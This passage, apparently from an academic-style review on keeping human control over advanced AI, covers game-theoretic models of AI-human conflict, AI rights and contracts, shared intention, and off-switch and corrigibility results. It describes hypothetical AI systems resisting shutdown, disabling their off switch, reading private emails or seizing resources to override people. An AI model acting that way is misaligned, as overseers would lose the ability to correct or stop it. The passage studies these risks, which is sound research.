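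In a society of eight billion people and a trillion agents, people would be less than 1 per cent of the members. They could still keep control if the rules reserved the important roles for them, but every institution would be under pressure to give those roles to faster agents. Evans and colleagues say that people remain in the loop, but they don't explain what would keep them there.

### Contracts between people and machines

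In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, try to give humans and AI systems a reason to follow common rules. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and have their own goals.

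Salib and Goldstein's proposal applies to AI systems that have goals at odds with ours, can predict how people will react, and are moderately powerful, meaning roughly human level with a wide margin on both sides. Such a system might win a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of it. Salib and Goldstein do not assume that the systems are conscious, because the argument depends only on how the systems behave.

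#### Why both sides attack

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the police and courts would back the company if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower its owner and anyone who would help the owner. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other and receives a numerical payoff, with higher numbers being better for that side.

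| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other.

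The result depends on assuming that an attack offers a large gain and that striking is better than waiting to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to delete it. A peace treaty would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue.

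#### Why a right not to be deleted is too fragile

Humans might instead promise not to delete the AI but keep making it work for them. Let t be the value this promise transfers from humans to an AI that obeys. The AI then gets t, and humans get 5,000 − t. The AI prefers obeying to fighting only if t is more than 1,000, and humans prefer using the AI to ignoring it only if 5,000 − t is more than 3,000. Any t between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both conditions, and Salib and Goldstein use 1,500.

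If the prize for a successful attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no value of t works, because humans would have to give up both more than 1,000 and less than 999. Even when the arrangement works, people are, oddly, safe only while they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, attacking them would again be worthwhile.

The promise is also hard to believe because keeping it always requires people to give something up. If people expected AI to grow stronger, they would have a reason to break the promise and strike while they still could, and the AI would know this.

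#### How repeated trade changes the game

Trade differs from such a promise because both sides gain. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back, so neither side delivers. If a court will penalize whoever breaks the deal, keeping it is best for both. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side gains 3 from each completed deal.

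Each deal earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but an attack can succeed only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Ordinary courts can handle each of these small agreements, so the two sides don't need a single agreement too large for any court to enforce.

Trade does not remove the bad outcome, however. If one side is going to attack, the other still does better by attacking than by being caught unprepared, so each side has to believe that the other will trade. If p is the probability that it will, and V is the total each side would earn from trade, then trading is worth pV on average and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore better only if p is greater than 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

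| Deals expected | Each side's earnings from trade | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

When trade first becomes more worthwhile than attack, a side would have to be almost certain of the other's peaceful intentions to choose trade, but a little trust is enough if both expect a long future of trade. This is a good argument for establishing the law early, because a public, settled rule gives each side a reason to expect peace from the other.

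Impatience is a more serious difficulty. Salib and Goldstein leave it out, saying that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3 ÷ d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006. With one deal a day, trade would still be the better choice for a party that discounts the future by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one deal a week, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. No number of deals is enough for a party more impatient than that. Salib and Goldstein say the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that peace depends on how often the parties trade and how patient they are.

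It also depends on nobody knowing when trade will end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would do better to attack then than to let the other attack first. Expecting this, each would want to attack one deal earlier, and so on back to the first deal. An AI that could predict the year it would stop needing people would be in this position.

Evidence from human affairs gives the idea some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that finds less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany traded heavily in 1914 and still went to war. Salib and Goldstein's own example of Portugal is just as worrying, because the Inquisition there seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, which damaged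 the country's trade, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

### Hanson's comparison with generations

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should care more about living under the same law as future machines than about sharing values with them. He compares the choice to picking a country in which to retire. Retired people have little to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property, not to share their taste in music.

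Conflict with machines would then resemble conflict between generations. Younger people hold most of the jobs and fight the wars, and their values often differ from their parents'. They could take the savings of the old by force, but they rarely do. One reason is that the same courts and banks protect their own savings, so they could not easily remove that protection from the old without putting their own property at risk. Hanson hopes that machines would likewise leave humans' property alone if they relied on the same laws to keep peace among themselves.

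The comparison explains how a weaker group can live safely among a stronger one without controlling its values, which most alignment proposals assume is impossible. But the young also have reasons for restraint that machines would lack. Many love their parents, and nearly all expect to be old one day, whereas no AI expects to become human.

A society can also enforce the law among its own members and ignore it for others. European settlers in North America honoured contracts with one another while breaking treaties with the peoples whose land they wanted. Machines could do the same, since they could presumably tell human property from their own easily. Hanson's argument is strongest when human and machine property are so closely linked that nobody can seize one without endangering the other, for example when both own shares in the same companies.

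### Whether trade would keep people fed and free

Retired people can live on their savings, but anyone without savings needs something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in the long run if human work becomes worthless to AI. They argue that, because of comparative advantage, human work might keep its value even after AI is better at every job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She pays an accountant $300 to do it instead, although the accountant takes twice as long.

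An AI could copy itself, so it would not run short of time as the lawyer does, but it might run short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Steering repair robots would use computing time that could go to finding primes, so the AI may prefer to pay people to maintain its servers. Human workers don't run on chips, so employing them would leave the AI's chips free to find primes.

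The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The same would apply to farmland if the AI wanted it for data centres or solar panels. Their proposal therefore works best if chips remain scarce and energy stays plentiful, and neither is guaranteed.

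Even if an AI were short only of chips, it might pay people too little to live on. If an hour of server maintenance would take $50 worth of the AI's computing time, the AI would pay a person up to $50 to do it instead. If better robots cut the computing needed to 50 cents' worth, it would pay at most 50 cents an hour, or $5 for a ten-hour day. The worker would go hungry even though the trade benefited both sides in the economist's sense. Horses also had a comparative advantage over tractors in some work, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

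People would be better placed than horses because they can own property and vote. They could tax AI earnings or live on rent from land and income from shares. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. Salib and Goldstein see this as one of the main benefits of giving AIs rights. As long as people controlled the courts and could enforce their judgments, the arrangement could pass both the welfare test and the power test.

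But peace lasts in Salib and Goldstein's game because neither side gains by attacking, though attack remains possible. An AI that could defeat humanity but chose to trade would still have power over it. Their analysis excludes systems strong enough to be certain of winning, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. A superintelligence could well be such a system, and contracts would then help mainly in the years before it arrived.

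AI systems could also weaken people's control by growing rich, without attacking anyone. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights such as the vote. Companies can't vote either, yet governments that depend on their taxes have reason to give way to them. An AI that grew rich through honest trade could gain the same influence, and might want to change the law that lets people tax it.

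## Whether people and machines can share intentions

An AI that grew rich through honest trade would still have its own aims, and people would need the law to protect them from it. They might need much less protection if machines shared their aims and planned with them. It also matters who makes the laws, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, laws that everyone establishes together have a different status from laws that one party imposes on the rest.

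Philosophers have worked out in some detail what it takes to share an intention, mostly by thinking about two people walking or painting a house together. An invented example shows how far their accounts fit AI. Marta, an epidemiologist, is planning an 18-month study with an AI agent to find out whether night shifts cause heart disease in nurses. The agent searches the literature, writes the code and drafts the papers. Marta gets the data from hospitals and decides what to publish.

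### Plans that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intentions out of the plans that individuals make for themselves. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to get a ticket there, and she rules out a trip to Paris on the same days. She can work out later how to get from the airport to her sister's house. When two people share an intention to travel to Boston, each has a plan of this kind about what they will do together. Bratman gives five conditions that together are enough:

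| Condition | Marta's agent |
|---|---|
| Each intends that they make the trip together | Appears to meet it |
| Each intends that they do so partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car | Appears to meet it |
| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way | Appears to meet it |
| Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal | Mostly fails |
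| All of this is out in the open, so that each can know it from evidence | Meets it only in part |

Current agents are good at the planning itself. Marta's agent can divide the study into stages, schedule the analysis for after the hospital data arrive, and revise the plan when a hospital drops out. If Marta decides to leave out part-time nurses, the agent rewrites its code to match.

People disagree about whether an agent that does this intends anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, held that AI systems were not agents, because reasons could not move them. That describes his main example, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, much better than it describes an agent that drops a statistical method after Marta explains what is wrong with it. Bratman's account is also easier for the agent to satisfy, because he allows that other psychological mechanisms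 could serve the same function as his conditions, and that much of what people intend together may be implicit. If an intention is whatever plays the right part in planning, Marta's agent may well have some.

The agent could still have intentions without sharing any. Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. Bratman thinks there may be creatures that make plans and skilfully anticipate one another, yet cannot share an intention. An agent that adapts to Marta only in the way it adapts to a slow website would be one of them.

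The agent does worst on the fourth condition. If Marta quietly loses interest in the study, the agent carries on until it finishes, runs out of budget or is told to stop. Marta, in turn, would continue with a competitor's agent if the company withdrew this one. The condition matters because it explains how someone can intend something that is only partly up to her. Each traveller can count on the other to keep going as long as she does. Bratman mentions an exception for a person who controls how someone else acts, and who can therefore simply intend that they act that way. That describes Marta's position better, since she gives the agent instructions and doesn't need to rely on its commitment. A superintelligence might one day have the same control over her.

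As for openness, Marta can read the agent's plan and ask it what it is trying to do. But training also shapes its answers, and researchers can't yet reliably check them against what happens inside the network. Marta's human colleagues could deceive her too, but she has spent her life learning to read people.

### A commitment to each other

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, thinks that no collection of personal intentions amounts to a shared one. In her example, Alice asks Ben what he is doing, and Ben gestures towards Celia and says they are going shopping. If Alice concluded that Ben intends to go shopping and Celia intends to go shopping, Ben might be irritated, because he was talking about what the two of them intend together. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), Gilbert argues that a shared intention is a joint commitment to intend something "as a body".

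Such a commitment can arise from a brief exchange, as when one person suggests going to the library this afternoon and the other says "Sure". It can even arise without an agreement, as when someone tells two people to go to London together and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Once it exists, each party owes it to the other to do their part, and neither can call it off alone.

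Bratman doubts that sharing an intention always creates obligations. The members of a string quartet, for example, could insist that they owe one another nothing and still play together superbly.

Marta's agent will readily say "sure" to her proposal, but little else about their arrangement resembles a joint commitment. She can delete the agent this afternoon without its consent, and few people would think she had wronged it. The company that runs it can replace it halfway through the study with a new version that has read the notes but never agreed to anything. These failures come from how people treat AI systems, so making the agent more capable would not fix them. Contracts of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose would partly fix them, because an AI that could sue would have a say in how an agreement ends.

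### Joint goals and joint attention

The psychologist Michael Tomasello approached shared intentions by studying how children learn to cooperate. He argues that partners need a joint goal, which each knows they are pursuing together, and joint attention, in which each knows that both are attending to the same thing. In experiments he published with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen in 2006, an adult played a cooperative game with a toddler or a young chimpanzee and then suddenly stopped. The toddlers tried to get the adult to start again, but the chimpanzees never did.

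Marta's agent would pass a version of this test if someone had set it up to send her a reminder after a week of silence. An automatic calendar can do the same, so a reminder is poor evidence that the agent treats the study as something the two of them are doing together. It would be better evidence if the agent noticed, without any instruction about reminders, that Marta had stopped working on her part, and tried to find out why.

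Joint attention works well over an afternoon but is less reliable over 18 months. When Marta asks about the odd point on a chart, the agent can usually identify which one she means. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, however, so on a long project it works from notes and summaries. By October, these may no longer include a remark Marta made in March, and she may not realise that it is missing.

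### A partner or an extension

Jörg Noller, a philosopher in Munich, sees AI as an extension of human action, neither just a tool nor humanlike (*Extended human agency*, 2024). He would therefore not describe Marta's agent as a partner. AI systems learn from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and someone outside the system always has to set the purpose it works towards. On this view, the only intention in the study is Marta's, and the agent extends what she can do to carry it out.

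This is a good description of an agent that follows detailed instructions, but it fits less well as the instructions become more general, as they are in the research that Claude leads at Anthropic. If Marta asks only whether night work harms nurses, the agent has to choose which illnesses to count, how many years to follow people and what would amount to harm. Marta still sets the overall purpose, but the agent has chosen most of the narrower purposes that serve it.

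### The argument that sharing removes power

Suppose that future machines met every one of these conditions. One could then argue that people would have no reason to fear their power:

1. One party has power over another only if their wills are opposed.
2. Parties who share an intention do not have opposed wills.
3. So technology that shares our intentions has no power over us.

No single author seems to defend this whole argument, which this section assembles from views that support parts of it. *Embracing The New Natural*, a philosophical essay about AI in science-fiction films, comes closest. It predicts that people and machines will evolve together into a kind of symbiosis, and argues that the main thing people stand to lose is their obsession with dominance. People who insist on treating machine minds as unnatural may bring about the conflict they fear.

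The essay draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who uses "composite intentionality" for cases in which human intentionality is added to a technology's. But in this branch of philosophy, "intentionality" means being directed at something, which doesn't require a plan. A radio telescope is directed at a galaxy, and an astronomer is directed at the image it produces. Together they reveal something she could not see alone, although the telescope intends nothing. So composite intentionality does not show that people and machines can share intentions. The author also concedes that competition would remain possible, and hopes only that people could come to think of it in non-violent terms.

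Noller supports part of the conclusion, writing that people should not picture AI as a new power above them, because it depends on human purposes. Amigud (2024), in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, similarly thinks that a machine is unlikely to compete for power on its own initiative. He complains that writers who fear a power-hungry AI never explain why it would model itself on Machiavelli's Prince when it could equally well imitate Winnie-the-Pooh, gamble online or take part in TikTok challenges. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that machines want power for its own sake. But an AI that gambled would have a use for money, so Bostrom's argument about useful means applies to it too.

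Noller and Amigud's reasoning also cannot support the argument from shared intentions. They deny that the machine has a will of its own, while the argument assumes a machine whose will agrees with ours. A machine without a will has no intentions to share, and any power it brings belongs to the people who direct it. If a machine did have a will, it could share our intentions, but it could also stop sharing them.

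### Why agreement leaves power in place

The first premise is mistaken because having power is different from using it. Marta's department head may approve of everything she does and still be able to close her study tomorrow.

A defender could weaken the premise so that power requires only wills that might become opposed. But then the second premise would have to rule out any future disagreement between parties who share an intention, and none of the three accounts does that. Bratman's fourth condition even covers cases where one party drops out.

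The second premise is doubtful even while the sharing lasts. Bratman says that a shared intention gives people a framework for bargaining, among other things, and people who agreed on everything would have nothing to bargain about. Two people who intend to paint a house together may want different colours or have different reasons for painting it. Marta wants to protect nurses, while her agent may have learned to produce whatever its users rate highly. Both reasons favour doing the study, but they could favour different actions if the results turned out to be dull.

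Suppose the study involves 1,000 decisions, and Marta and her agent agree on all but ten, which might include whether to publish at all. At present Marta settles those ten, because she can stop the agent. If the agent controlled the data, the money and the computers, it could settle them itself, even though the two had shared an intention throughout.

*Embracing The New Natural* discusses at length the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL and the astronauts are on the same mission to Jupiter. HAL kills members of the crew after learning that they plan to switch it off. The story makes sense, which shows that a common aim does not rule out opposed wills, though a film is not evidence about real machines.

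Agreement also doesn't guarantee coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* explains that Bratman requires only that people intend their plans to fit, so they could share an intention even if their plans didn't fit at all. When two people's plans don't fit, one of them usually notices in time. But a machine that worked thousands of times faster than Marta could carry out its half of a badly matched plan before she had read the first page.

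Worse, one party can produce the agreement. In Chalmers's example, a superintelligence changes people's values so that they are fulfilled, and afterwards everyone's intentions match. Bratman discusses hard cases for the claim that sharing an intention creates obligations, in which people take part because the other party has coerced or deceived them. These cases are even harder for the claim that sharing an intention excludes power, since coercion is clearly an exercise of power.

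The people in philosophers' examples of shared intention are equals mostly because philosophers choose such examples. In a 2008 draft, *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman considers only small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. He includes two people singing a duet and friends going to New York together, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. Yet the players and their conductor presumably all intend to perform the symphony, even though the conductor sets the tempo. People living with a superintelligence would have more in common with the children on the school trip than with the friends.

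Shared intentions would still be very valuable. In Salib and Goldstein's account, people and machines attack each other because their goals conflict, and a machine that wanted what people want would have far less to gain from an attack. Formal models in which a machine learns a person's goals are meant to bring much the same benefit. Such a machine would help with the welfare test because it would make people more likely to fare well, but it would not pass the power test for that reason alone, because it could still act without them.

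### Whether a promise could bind a superintelligence

A joint commitment looks more promising because each party owes it to the other not to end it alone. But this obligation doesn't limit what either party can do. If a superintelligence abandoned the commitment, people would have a justified complaint but might have no other recourse.

Long before AI agents were common, Dennett challenged his students at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract for itself, not on behalf of an owner. He thought that robots, like Superman, are too invulnerable to make a credible promise, even if they understand the clauses. Locking one up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had stored its software. He compares this to a world in which people make weekly backups of themselves. Someone could dive headfirst off a high bridge on Saturday,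 and a copy restored from Friday night's backup could watch the video on Sunday.

Salib and Goldstein have a partial answer to this, because an AI that owned property could lose it. A backup does not bring back chips that a court has confiscated. But the penalty works only if the AI needs those chips and the court can take them. A joint commitment can therefore help keep an existing balance of power, but it can't create one between people and a machine that courts can't penalize.

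Most people keep most of their promises without thinking about penalties, and a machine might do the same because it cared about keeping its word. Like the subjects of a benevolent king, we would then be safe as long as its character stayed good, but we would have no remedy if it changed.

### Whose intentions the machine would share

So far, "our intentions" has meant Marta's. Humanity as a whole intends very little together, and accounts of shared intention become harder to apply as groups grow. Bratman sets larger groups aside. Gilbert thinks her approach can apply to whole populations, including what the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro calls massively shared intentions. But large groups usually act together because someone has authority over the members. Conscripts fight a war together, for example, although many would rather be at home. An AI could share a government's intention to win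 the war and still override the wishes of most of the people fighting it.

Amigud argues that technology will always be a proxy for human interests, but he thinks it naive to suppose that AI serves everyone's interests equally. When people say "we have AI", they confuse access with control. A machine has an inventor and an owner, and its design will predictably favour the designer. Suppose the company behind Marta's agent also sells scheduling software to hospitals. The company would have a reason to prefer mild conclusions about night shifts. If the agent slightly favoured cautious statistical methods, that would serve the company's interest, and Marta would struggle to detect it.

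Amigud's claim that technology will *forever* remain a proxy is weaker. He doubts that a Singularity can happen, partly because he thinks computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. His evidence includes Galactica, a scientific language model that Meta withdrew in 2022, three days after its release, because it got facts wrong. Those were failures of early systems, and AI has since produced mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. His point about owners doesn't depend on these limits, and it becomes more important as the machines improve.

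*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) gives a darker account of the owners. Davis uses "Singularity" for the merger of people with machines, and argues that companies' pursuit of it helps make the corporation the highest authority over social life. Drawing on the scholar Joshua Barkan, he says corporations have the rights of citizens without the corresponding responsibilities. He expects the wealth from AI to help some of them escape governments altogether, and mentions the investor Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any country's territory.

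Davis infers much about corporate motives from a few wealthy men's interest in living forever, and he calls the outcome possible, not probable. But his question about who benefits doesn't depend on that inference. If a machine perfectly shared the intentions of the company that owned it, the argument from shared intentions would at best reassure the owners. Everyone else would face a company much better able to get its way. Dennett quotes a similar warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. Wiener was less afraid of what machines would do by themselves than of what "a human being or a block of human beings" might do with them to control everyone else.

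In a Big Think video, *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, Dennett says that we are much better off with tools than with colleagues, and that a tool can be extremely clever without purposes of its own or a drive to compete. He wanted the law to reflect this difference by requiring operators of powerful systems to have a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and by penalising companies that hide their products' flaws or give them fake human touches. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes his worry that people would give machines authority "far beyond their competence".

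If machines were only tools, none would have a will opposed to ours, which is an advantage, but none would share our intentions either. Wiener's block of human beings would also still hold the tools. AI companies, however, are building and selling agents that pursue a goal for hours with little supervision, because customers get more done that way than by directing every step.

Even tools can leave people vulnerable. Dennett notes that most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates lost the ability after they began eating fruit. He thinks people come to depend on new technology in the same way, until "options become obligatory". If Marta could no longer run a study without her agent, the company that supplied it would have power over her, even if the agent carried out her plans faithfully.

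## Machines built to learn and serve human goals

A machine could be useful to Marta without sharing an intention with her in any of the philosophers' senses. Its makers could build it to pursue her goals and to stay unsure what those goals are until it has evidence. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled this idea mathematically as the assistance game. The machine's uncertainty would give it a reason to let people stop it.

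### One payoff that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game for one person and one machine. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose their actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ and the machine does not. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ, revises these as it watches what she does, and tries to make the total reward as large as it can.

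The machine helps a person achieve her goals without adopting them as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee every morning, it should bring her coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

In an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches an expert at work and infers the expert's goal. This assumes that the expert behaves as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows the machine is learning can often do better by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she considered only the two items she makes herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses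 0.04, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the same payoff, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither is written into their goals.

### Why an uncertain machine would keep its off switch

Self-preservation is on Bostrom's list of means that serve almost any goal. Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine would nevertheless let someone switch it off. Their machine can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to press the switch. Let U be what the action is worth to the person, which the machine does not know, and let switching off be worth 0. Then:

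1. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the machine considers possible. Switching off is worth 0.
2. A faultless person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)].
3. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0.
4. The same holds for the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the machine is unsure whether the action would help or do harm. The person's decision works like free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

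Suppose Marta's agent is about to drop part-time nurses from her study. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she would welcome the simpler analysis, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that part-timers are the nurses she most wants to help, in which case dropping them would be worth −20 to her.

| The agent's choice | She would welcome it (80%) | She would hate it (20%) | Average |
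|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless Marta | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Now suppose Marta makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 2, so the agent would do better to act at once.

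After a year of working with Marta, the agent might put the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if e is below about 2 per cent. If Marta makes one wrong decision in twenty, the agent stops deferring to her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a machine with no uncertainty will not defer to a fallible person. Asking also takes up Marta's time. Even if she never made mistakes, deferring would now gain only 0.2, compared with 4 in the first case, so the agent would stop asking if it counted interrupting her as a loss of more than 0.2.

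This need not harm Marta. If the agent's 99 per cent is accurate, ignoring her mistakes leaves her better off by her own standards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar result by Milli, Russell and others, in which a machine that acts on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that obeys her literally. But such a machine is built to learn, and it defers to her less as it does.

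#### People who err mostly when little is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a more realistic person, who makes most of her mistakes in unimportant cases. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and her choices depend strongly on the action's true worth. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess, so the second term is what the machine would lose if her interventions were random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is sure of its task, and the toddler's choices have little to do with road safety, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

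Engineers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the machine has.

#### What the machine knows and the person doesn't

The result assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Marta's agent might instead disable its switch, read her old emails to find out what she thinks about part-timers, and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

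It also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown. Suppose the agent has seen a data correction that makes an alarming step harmless, and Marta has not. Given what she knows, she would be right to stop the agent, so it expects to serve her better by not giving her the chance. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less. A superintelligence would nearly always know things that people don't, so this version of the game describes it better than the original.

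### A helper in Minecraft

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant tries to help a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

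A standard training method failed because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In the team's own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as the chess program AlphaZero does. The assistant practised with simulated builders, which the team based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Simulations that assumed people build as efficiently as possible predicted real people badly, so the team combined planning with imitation of the recordings.

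Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants they trained the way companies begin training language models. The first predicted a builder's next move and made that move when confident, like autocomplete. The second was further trained to copy an expert human helper. In a separate study, 16 people each built a house alone and with three different helpers they had been told nothing about.

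| Helper | Actions by simulated builder | Share of house the helper built | Helpfulness, rated by real people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% | – |
| Copy of an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break other wrong ones itself.

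The study is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond very simple environments. It is weaker evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch and so the study could not test whether it would let people turn it off. A Minecraft house also has an exact, fixed blueprint, so a program can count the wrong blocks, but nobody could write such a blueprint for what people want from their lives.

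Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make the standard method work by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks instead of for the pair's joint progress. The assistant became slightly more helpful, but they warn that this change could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

### When the machine starts with the wrong model

In all these games the machine is unsure what the person wants but correct about the range of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the machine is wrong about that range. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates +54 where the truth is −50. For this machine the risky action looks better in either case, so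 it ignores her advice. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that shutting down would deprive her of 54. Disaster follows in 5 per cent of games. This is an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the 2 gained in the best outcome.

The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's goals, as the theory requires, but treats the formula it uses to interpret them as certain. Carey points out that people most need a shutdown button when everything else has gone wrong, including the programming that should make the machine obey it. If engineers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the average result rises to 0.9, but a faulty machine may then avoid any situation in which someone could give the command.

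A machine can become impossible to correct even without a bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot initially gives her shape a probability of b, it updates that to 2b ÷ (1 + b) after she places a block at the side. When b is 0.25, the updated probability is only 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot completes the wrong shape by placing its block at the side. Whenever b starts below one third, she cannot prevent the robot from completing the wrong shape.

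Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot interpret her moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that obvious by building upwards, so a block at the side means she doesn't want it. They prove that, in a certain class of games, this lets the person correct the robot in one move. However, her goal must still be on the robot's list. If she wanted a third shape that its designers had not thought of, the robot would treat her signals as evidence for one of the other two.

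*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on uncertainty. It proves that no single reward can make a machine meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem of a broad class. It therefore gives the machine separate goals in a strict order, with the safety goals first, so no gain on the task can outweigh safety. This answers Carey's worry about errors in the task reward, but engineers would still have to get the safety goals right.

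### When people want different things

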